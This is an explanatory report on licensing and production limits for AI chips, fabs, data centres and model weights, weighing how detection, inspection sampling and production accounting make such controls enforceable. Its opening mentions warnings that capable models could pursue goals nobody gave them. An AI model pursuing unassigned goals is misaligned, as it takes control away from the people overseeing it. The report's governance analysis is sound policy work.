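# Licensing and production limits for AI chips and models, and how far each depends on detection

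## Licences, production limits and what they are applied to

Developers create advanced AI models by training computer programs. Thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data, and the training software adjusts the numbers inside the program until it performs well. The trained models can write software, hold conversations and assist with scientific research. Researchers have also warned that more capable models could make mass surveillance easier, pursue goals that nobody gave them, or help people design biological weapons. A government that wants to act on these warnings has two basic instruments, licences and production limits.

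A licence is permission that someone must obtain before making, selling, renting or using something. With driving licences, for example, the state tests drivers, passes most of them and can withdraw the permission later. Licensed and unlicensed drivers share the same roads. A production limit is a ban, cap or quota on how much of something may exist, whoever makes it. In many fisheries, a government sets a total catch for the season, and once the boats have landed that amount, fishing stops for every skipper, even those who have never broken the rules.

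Registration, licences, quotas and bans range from mild to harsh. Registration only requires owners to tell the authorities what they have. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A licence also requires approval, which an official can refuse. A quota caps the total, which limits even applicants whom officials would otherwise approve, and a ban sets that cap at zero.

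Actual rules mix these. The US conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China put a quota inside a licence. The exporter must show that the computing power it sends will not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States for use there (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). At the far end of the range, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, meaning the data-centre processors that train and run large models, not the graphics cards in home computers.

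### From chip-making machines to running copies

The making of an advanced model passes through several stages, and a government could apply either instrument at almost any of them.

Licences and production limits can apply as early as the equipment used to make chips. The hardest machines to obtain print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML, makes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes how they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government can require a licence to export these machines, or limit how many ASML may build. The same rules could cover silicon wafers and other materials.

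The machines go into chip factories, known as fabs. According to Barnett and colleagues, an authority could watch for new fabs being built, allow a fab to make only authorised designs, cap the number of chips it produces, or close it and confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity readings.

A finished piece of silicon is only part of an AI chip. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, combines one logic die, which does the arithmetic, with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to the Institute for Progress. Governments can therefore control memory and packaging as well as the logic die. The assembled chip is a product that is sold, and governments already know how to license sales and exports. They could also keep a register that records each chip's successive owners.

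Operators install thousands of the chips together in data centres with cooling, fast networking and a large supply of electricity. Some AI developers own their data centres, but most rent computing time from cloud companies. A government could license the construction of a large site or the rental of its capacity, and cap the computing power available at one site or to one customer.

A training run then occupies much of such a site, often for weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a large run has 25 or more zeros. Lawmakers attach duties to that total through a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,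 2026). A licensing law would go further and make the developer wait for permission. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues object that licensing would raise barriers to competition, centralise power and give large firms a chance to capture the regulator. A cap would forbid any developer from exceeding the threshold, and Barnett's plan for restraining AI in *The Closing Window* (2026) is built around such a cap.

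The training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open-weight models (those that anyone may download) take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. A government could forbid developers to publish weights, or require a licence to export them. The United States introduced such an export licence in January 2025 for closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), and withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

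Finally, a government could regulate the copies of a model in use. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the trained model. A government could license the companies that offer a model to the public, or restrict who may use its most dangerous abilities. It would struggle to apply such rules to every copy, and Sastry and colleagues consider doing so neither feasible nor desirable.

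A control applied late in this chain is close to the harm the government fears but has to cover many objects, while an early one covers few objects but is blunt. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, illustrate this bluntness with AlphaFold 2, which outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model trained with that much compute would also catch harmless models trained with the same amount.

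### Detectability, distinguishability and scarcity

Detectability is how likely an outside party is to notice that a thing or activity exists, in time to act. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) points out that if a monitor discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

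Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of something from a permitted one. During the test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s, seismologists could record a tremor and still be unsure whether an earthquake or an underground nuclear explosion had caused it. Daley also gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Large computing clusters pose the same problem. Outsiders can find them by their power use and cooling, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

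Scarcity depends on both how few independent sources can supply a thing and how hard it is to substitute. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, but some analysts cited by Sastry and colleagues think manufacturers could make high-end chips with other equipment, though considerably less efficiently. If they are right, a monopoly on EUV machines gives less control over high-end chips than the market share suggests.

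Scarcity and visibility are separate properties, though people often conflate them because large AI data centres are conspicuous and their chips come from few firms. Only a handful of developers can produce a frontier model, so a new one is scarce, but an employee could copy its weights without anyone outside noticing. If fifty companies learned to build advanced chip factories, each factory would be as visible as before, but a government would have many more of them to deal with.

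The remedies also differ. Satellite images and electricity records help find a hidden site, but they do little to show what runs on a known one. For that, an inspector needs usage logs or access to the building. More inspection of either kind will not restore scarcity once new suppliers have appeared. Daley similarly distinguishes ways of evading a limit on training. A secret cluster is a detection problem, while a run split across several firms or countries is an accounting problem, because each part may be in plain view and below the threshold. Better algorithms are a third case, because they let a developer obey the limit and still reach the capability it was meant to prevent.

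### The case for controlling computing hardware

Much of the current interest in regulating chips goes back to a long report that Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024. They credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang with highlighting the possibility early, and they added a systematic argument. Developers need data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people to make a model, and they argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties.

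On this account, compute is detectable because large-scale training requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a negotiated power supply. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas deleting the original of a published algorithm leaves every downloaded copy in place. Compute is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, while nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. A few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, which makes the other three properties easier to exploit.

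Compute is the only input that the report scores high on all four properties. For detectability, quantifiability and supply-chain concentration, the scores of the inputs, and of the trained model that comes out, are:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
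| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the report's own judgements, and several of its authors worked at OpenAI. In their summary of the report, Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The comparison is still persuasive because it rests mostly on the physical fact that two people can use the same algorithm at once but cannot both use the full power of the same chip.

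Sastry and colleagues do not include distinguishability among the four properties, but they acknowledge the difficulty when discussing detectability. They write that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, with some loss of privacy, and separate AI work from everything else on the site. They also acknowledge that a few data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants. The "high" score therefore applies more to finding large buildings full of chips than to identifying what those chips are computing.

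The argument may also weaken over time. As algorithms and chips improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given level of ability, so a project with a fixed goal becomes harder to detect. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models of any given year will probably still need exceptional amounts of compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. That reply is useful to a government concerned with the most capable models, but offers little to one that fears a particular ability, such as weapon design, in a model of any size.

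Lawmakers adopted the reasoning before anyone had built a way to verify the figures it depends on. Ansari compares the EU's threshold, a US reporting order that the White House revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and finds that all three rely on developers' self-reported compute figures.

### Units of measurement

FLOP measure the total computation in a training run. Two other units measure the hardware's maximum speed.

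US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, doubled because each step counts as two operations, then multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. In that text, a TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a chip in the most tightly controlled class. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, judging by The Vanguard USA, which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of these chips.

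An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, and it lets analysts add up clusters of different chips. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that chips in use can perform below their specifications. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026.

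An H100's TPP of about 16,000 in 8-bit numbers means about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 H100s at their theoretical peak would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP in about six days and reach 10^26 in about two months. Real clusters run slower than that. An official who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore estimate the largest run it could have completed in a given time, but cannot tell from the count alone whether such a run took place. Controls at every stage, from the fab to the copied file, have some form of this gap between what an official can count and what a rule forbids, so enforcing each one depends on what someone is able to see.

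## How much must be detected for a licence or a production limit to work

Inspectors never see everything, so anyone who designs a licence or a production limit has to work out how much inspectors must see to make breaking the rule not worthwhile. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

### When a violation stops paying

Take some invented figures. A company could gain $100 million by training a large model without the licence it needs. If inspectors catch it, it forfeits that gain and loses $300 million in fines and cancelled contracts. With a probability of detection p, the company can expect to gain (1 − p) × 100 and to lose p × 300. The two amounts are equal at p = 25%, and at any higher probability the company does better to obey. For any gain G and loss L, a violation does not pay when

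p > G / (G + L)

The required risk of detection depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. If the loss is nine times the gain, the risk must exceed 10%. If they are equal, it must exceed 50%, and if the loss is a ninth of the gain, it must exceed 90%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty and is deciding whether to cheat.

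The modern form of this reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker's offender keeps the gain even when convicted and pays a penalty f, so an offence is not worthwhile for someone indifferent to risk when p > G/f. The two conditions match if the penalty includes giving back the gain. The difference matters for AI because a court can fine a company but may be unable to recall a model that others have already copied. If the company in the example keeps its $100 million and pays $300 million, the risk of detection has to exceed 33% instead of 25% to deter it.

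Becker also concluded that a government facing offenders who are indifferent to risk could spend very little on detection and impose enormous penalties instead, because raising a fine costs society almost nothing, unlike paying for police and courts. But he noted that in American data on serious crimes, offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Still, a government has some freedom to substitute punishment for detection when it deals with a smuggler or a company within reach of its courts.

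Penalties can do much less to make up for weak detection when the violator is a powerful state, because nobody can impose a large enough L. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. In a 1961 article that The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quotes, he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough." Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state values a lead in AI at $10 billion and expects sanctions to cost it $1 billion. To deter it, inspectors would need a 91% chance of catching it, or 99% if it expects sanctions of only $100 million.

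The penalties in existing treaties can be small. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, specifies no penalties for a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, may suspend its assistance and ask for materials back, but Baker doubts that this deters a country determined to get a bomb. He also recounts how the United States detected Russia developing a missile that a 1987 treaty had banned, and accused it of doing so. Five years after the accusation, Russia had nonetheless deployed some of the missiles, though fewer than 100.

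### Detection in time

Daley's warning about late discovery also affects the inequality, because p has to be the probability of detection while someone can still take the gain away. Suppose an unlawful training run lasts three months, and an inspector visits the site once a year, on a random day, with a test that recognises such a run 95% of the time. The visit has a one-in-four chance of falling within the run, so p is about 24%.

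How quickly the gain from a violation builds up depends on the activity. In one of Avenhaus's models, it grows steadily for as long as the violation goes undetected. A hidden cluster that earns $50 million a month by renting out its chips, and faces a $200 million penalty, would break even after four months. Most of a training run's value, by contrast, arrives when the model is finished. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses similar problems, using inspection games with a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose.

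The IAEA plans its visits around such a deadline. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the stated objective of the agency's safeguards, which is timely detection of diverted nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". According to Baker, inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. For AI, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, suggests that inspectors look for runs a fraction of the forbidden size and check chips on a rolling basis, so that they could step in before a run crosses the limit.

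The inequality also leaves out parties who do not want to cheat. The IAEA describes its inspections as an assurance that countries are keeping their promises, and notes that distrust could be a motive for acquiring nuclear weapons. The same may hold for AI, because a government that suspects a rival of secret training has more to gain from training in secret itself. Reliable inspection can therefore lower G as well as raise p.

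### Telling lawful from unlawful

Under a total ban, an inspector who finds a forbidden item has found a violation. The 1987 INF Treaty, which Russia later violated, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Baker points out that keeping or improving such missiles would require test flights over the forbidden distances, so tracking flights could be enough to reveal a violation. New START, a later treaty, reduced long-range weapons without abolishing them, so inspectors had to count the warheads on missiles. Even under a ban, inspectors must be able to recognise the forbidden item. US intelligence statements suggest that observers may have been unable to identify Russia's new missile as an INF violation until late in its test programme.

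Under a licence, inspectors have to find the object and then decide whether it is lawful. Suppose that a country has 1,000 computing clusters and that the operators of 10 of them are breaking the terms of their licences. Inspectors have a test, perhaps based on patterns of power use, that raises an alarm at 95% of the unlawful clusters and at 5% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented, and they flatter the test. The average result would be:

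| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful clusters | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Lawful clusters | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or 16%, point to a real violation. The test catches almost every violation, but lawful clusters outnumber unlawful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on lawful clusters produces most of the alarms. An alarm is more likely to be correct when fewer operators obey. If 100 clusters were unlawful, 68% of the 140 alarms would be correct.

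False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest operators may be accused too. In Avenhaus's model, if false alarms occur with probability α and each costs an honest party F, the condition becomes p > (G + αF) / (G + L). The direct effect is usually small. In the example of the $100 million gain and $300 million loss, a 5% chance of a false alarm costing $40 million raises the threshold from 25% to 25.5%. The larger problem is the work of investigating 59 sites to find fewer than 10 violators, and the resentment of the honest operators, who have to open their facilities and perhaps their secrets to inspectors.

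Inspectors can reduce the problem by testing in stages. Baker compares this to epidemiologists who screen many people cheaply with pooled samples and then test a smaller group more precisely. If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first, about 11 or 12 of the 59 clusters would fail both, and 78% of those would be real violators. However, the two tests together would miss about one violator in ten. The errors also may not be independent, because a lawful cluster with an unusual pattern of power use will fail every test that relies on power use.

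Requiring everyone to register large clusters can help enforcement more than a better sensor. Lawful owners would have little reason not to register, and an inspector who found an unregistered site would have found a breach without needing to know what the machines compute. Baker makes this argument about nuclear facilities, which countries rarely have a peaceful reason to hide. In effect, the requirement adds a narrow but total ban on undeclared sites to the licensing system.

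Declarations also help when they are false, because they force a cheat to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. If a government reports only its total number of missiles, a rival needs to know most of its bases to prove the figure wrong, whereas one inspection can disprove a figure for a single base. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

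The authorities can also shift the burden of proof. The IAEA may report a country whose compliance it cannot verify, without proving a diversion, although Baker notes that in practice it tends to wait for clearer evidence. For AI, *Chinchilla* treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. None of this reveals forbidden training on declared and licensed chips. To catch that, inspectors need information about the computation itself.

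### Checking a sample

A register also saves inspectors from having to check every chip. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on the list is missing because the owner has secretly sold them or moved them elsewhere. An inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of turning up nothing wrong, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

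1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 10 million. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% doubles the number of checks, from 230 to about 460. Inspectors may not need such a high chance. For the company whose loss would be three times its gain, a 25% risk was enough, and 29 checks provide that.

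The inspector has to choose chips from the register, because choosing from the racks would never select a missing one. The owner could still claim that a requested chip was shipped the day before. Baker suggests requiring owners to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors always have a chance to see them. Serial numbers also need to be hard to counterfeit, or the owner could present a substitute.

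A fixed number of missing chips is harder to find in a larger stock. If the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate were single chips on one register and 10,000 had disappeared, the missing share would be 0.07%, and inspectors would need about 4,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding that one was missing. Baker considers a world with 2.5 billion chips, in which a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection would then require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. The IAEA, by his rough estimate, examines about 140,000 items a year, so even the higher figure is only about four times what its inspectors already do.

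*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* extends the method from detecting missing chips to detecting forbidden training. Each chip would occasionally store a trace of the model it was working on, and inspectors would look for a trace from an unlawful run. According to the paper's calculations, using fewer chips for longer barely helps a developer evade detection, because inspectors then have more time to reach each chip. Collusion helps more, because if ten companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, those chips make up a much smaller fraction of what an audit of one company would sample. The paper proposes sampling all companies' chips together, as if they had a single owner.

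These checks work only for declared stock, because inspectors draw their samples from the register. Even after 4,500 successful checks, they could not tell whether a warehouse was missing from it. The IAEA learned this from Iraq, which came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities in the early 1990s while inspections concentrated on declared ones. Finding undeclared sites requires other methods, such as satellite images, purchase records and informants, and no simple formula gives their chance of success.

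### What scarcity can replace

A limit can work with less detection when a machine has only one supplier. That supplier can use its own order book to refuse a factory another machine, without knowing how many the factory has hidden. Refusal works best when it applies to every customer. A supplier that refuses only some customers has to know who is behind each order, and this makes diversion possible, which is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer, place or use that nobody authorised.

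Scarcity also raises the reward for diversion. Suppose a chip sells lawfully for $30,000, a barred buyer will pay $60,000, and a smuggler who is caught loses $90,000 per chip. The gain is $30,000, and a 25% risk of detection is enough to deter. If tighter controls push the barred buyer's offer up to $120,000, the gain rises to $90,000 and the required risk doubles to 50%. Heavier penalties can offset this, but only if the government can impose them on the smuggler. Sastry and colleagues list such incentives for diversion and evasion among the risks of controlling compute. They also list decoupling, in which barred countries build their own supply chains, making the chips less scarce.

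Another weakness of a production limit is that it restricts new supply but leaves existing chips in place. In an invented example, 10 million AI chips are in use, factories add 5 million a year and owners retire a tenth of their chips each year. After five years without a limit, the stock would be about 26 million. If governments halved production, it would still grow to about 16 million. If they stopped production altogether, 5.9 million of the original 10 million chips would remain. The stock of any durable product would respond in a similar way, and buyers who expected a ban would buy more beforehand.

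In 2023, *Chinchilla* estimated that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, and warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them or add monitoring features to them. A training run small enough to fit on these unmonitored chips can stay hidden from inspectors. The paper expects the chips to matter less as faster ones replace them, which would probably happen under a licence because production would continue. A production ban would stop the replacement, so the old chips would remain among the best available, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them. A government that limits production therefore still needs to register and inspect the chips already sold.

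### Matching the control to the object

A production limit suits things that come from few sources and are easy to see, such as EUV machines and advanced chip factories, because inspectors can count them where they are made. If a product has few makers but is hard to find after it is sold, as AI chips are, the government has to license the buyer at the time of sale. Large data centres are easy to see, but many companies can build them, so no single supplier can prevent their construction by refusing to sell. The practical choice is to license and inspect each site. Published model weights are abundant and hard to find, so neither a licence nor a production limit does much once copies have spread.

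The same object can move between these groups. A chip is easy to count when it leaves the factory but hard to find a year later, and model weights are scarce until somebody publishes or steals them. The table describes each object at the stage where a government would most likely try to control it.

| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Production limit, checked by counting at the source (EUV machines, advanced chip factories) | Licence before each sale, with refusal of doubtful buyers (AI chips leaving the supplier) |
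| Abundant | Registration, site licences and inspections (large data centres) | Control before release, since neither instrument works well afterwards (published model weights) |

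## Limiting the production of AI chips

Barnett judges that governments could track new production of AI chips considerably more easily than chips that buyers already hold. Production passes through a handful of plants at known addresses, and the companies that run them already keep detailed records because a single top chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### The bottlenecks

A government could limit the machines that print chips, the fabs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the packaging plants. Very few firms supply each of these.

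ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. If a government asked ASML to refuse one customer, the company might therefore lose less than the full value of the order, because another customer could buy the machine.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of the logic dies in AI chips and, by Epoch AI's estimate, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. It also dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that leading AI chips use, which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base full of tiny wires. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how international AI agreements could be enforced,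 finds no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities for the world market. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

Among these bottlenecks, packaging and memory are more useful for limiting AI than logic dies, because capping them would do much less damage to other industries. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining dies went into products such as phones and ordinary computers. An inspector at a logic fab would therefore have to tell AI dies from all the others, whereas almost everything on a CoWoS line is an AI chip.

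### What a rival plant would look like

Building another fab to escape a production limit would take years, even for an experienced company. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it could buy machines from its usual suppliers and did not have to hide the project.

Observers would have several chances to notice such a project. They could see a very large building site, a new power connection and the recruitment of hundreds of specialists. Electricity records would help less than one might expect, because Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among many industrial sites with a steady, heavy load, along with smelters and paper mills. The machine orders would be more revealing. A toolmaker also learns a good deal after delivery, since ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to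 calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

A state that built its own machines could avoid foreign suppliers and their staff, but would need much longer. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today, and they expect this to hold for the coming years.

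### From export controls to a halt

Governments can limit production with increasingly severe measures. The least intrusive is an export control on chipmaking equipment, under which officials refuse to license sales to buyers who might make forbidden chips. The government doesn't need access to the foreign fab, but it must prevent resale through third countries. The control also doesn't remove machines already sold, which keep working as long as someone can maintain them.

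In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the authorities would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would record how many wafers enter the fab, how many dies pass the test, and which dies and memory stacks go into each finished chip. They would then check that the chip arrives at the destination listed in its papers.

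With those records, a government can enforce a production cap, but the cap's effect depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, the average Nvidia chip provides about 3.9 H100-equivalents and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. A cap of one million chips could allow from 600,000 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, and would encourage makers to put more silicon into each package. A cap on total computing power would avoid this, though officials would have to rate the computing power of every new design.

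The most severe measure is a halt in production. Koopmanschap and Barten would stop production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They regard a halt at all fabs as a last resort, but a feasible one because there are so few fabs. If logic fabs stopped but packaging lines kept running, finished chips would keep appearing for months. Epoch AI estimates that makers fabricate logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before.

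Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements or their verification. Six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two include production caps.

### A production account

Inspectors can check a factory's records in the way that an auditor checks a warehouse. Whatever was in stock at the start of the year, plus whatever the factory made, must have been shipped, scrapped or kept. Anything left over is unexplained:

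opening stock + output − shipments − scrap − closing stock = unexplained

With invented figures for one year:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 |
| Plus output | 10,000,000 |
| Minus shipments | 9,500,000 |
| Minus scrap | 300,000 |
| Minus closing stock | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

Many businesses would consider their records accurate with a gap of 1% of output, but here that gap amounts to 100,000 H100s, enough for a large cluster. At their theoretical peak, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

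The inspectors then have to decide whether the 100,000 chips went missing or never existed. Finished chips carry serial numbers, so they are fairly simple to count. Dies are harder to account for because many do not work. Suppose a fab prints 12.5 million dies and 80% of them pass testing. If the operator reports 79%, it can write off 125,000 good dies as scrap and remove them. A fab with a poor yield has more scrap in which to hide good dies. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of China's advanced chips at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%. Inspectors could reduce this risk by retesting a sample of the rejects and watching the operator destroy the rest.

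Unfinished chips are another source of error. If a chip ships 16 weeks after its logic die is made, a producer of 10 million chips a year has dies for about 3 million unshipped chips at any moment. A 3% error in counting those alone is more than 90,000 chips.

Because of such errors, inspectors cannot treat every gap as a theft. Suppose that honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100,000 chips, or 1% of annual output, and that inspectors raise an alarm when more than 200,000 chips are unexplained. They would wrongly accuse an honest producer in about 2% of years. They would miss a diversion of 200,000 chips, or 2% of output, half the time, and would have a 90% chance of noticing only if about 330,000 were diverted. Over five years, random errors would partly cancel and leave a typical gap of about 220,000 chips, but a meter or yield estimate that was always 1% off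 would leave a gap of 500,000.

Inspectors can better detect hidden chip production by comparing the records of different companies. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Hiding 100,000 of these chips would require 200,000 unrecorded logic dies and 800,000 unrecorded memory stacks, so the logic fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant would all have to falsify their records in matching amounts. These companies are often in different countries, but the check is much weaker if one government controls the whole supply chain.

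The account also doesn't show whether a recorded buyer is genuine. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got around US export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC. If those dies left TSMC as ordinary sales, the company's books would have balanced. Any production limit therefore has to work alongside a sales licence, which is meant to catch false buyers.

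### When smaller clusters become dangerous

As algorithms improve, an agreement that forbids dangerous models has to cover ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which controls would still work as the clusters shrink. They found that controlling new supply stays effective longer than searching for hidden capacity. Small data centres look like ordinary buildings, but chips pass through the same few plants whether they will join a cluster of 100,000 or of 100.

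Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because hidden sites cannot grow afterwards. A secret chip factory would undermine this, and a small one might be enough once a dangerous model needs only a few modest chips. They reply that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied, so the search for hidden clusters would fail before the search for hidden factories did.

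The finding covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, not consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also depends on tracking individual chips. If inspectors rely on totals instead, they need a much more accurate count as the threshold for cluster size falls. A 1% error on 10 million chips is enough to hide one cluster of 100,000 or 100 clusters of 1,000. To rule out even one cluster of 1,000, the count would need to be accurate to 0.01%.

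Barnett writes that governments could lose control over AI chip production if the supply chain spreads to more companies and countries, because inspectors would have many more plants to watch. They could also lose it if someone finds a way to make AI chips without enormous fabs, but he considers this more speculative and does not expect it soon. He thinks control over new production would be difficult to regain once lost, and advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated. At a minimum, he would let chip-making equipment go only to places that are likely to accept inspection later.

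### China's own production

The scarcity that makes these controls possible depends on whether China can supply itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the uncertainty of the estimate. Even that output depends heavily on memory that Huawei cannot easily replace:

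| Huawei chip | 2026 output | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled before controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

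Logic dies are less of a constraint. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to a 2025 forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

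All these figures are outsiders' estimates, and some count dies while others count chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies already in stock. The Ascend 910C and 950 each contain two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 of these chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. An inspector could establish the actual number by visiting the packaging plants.

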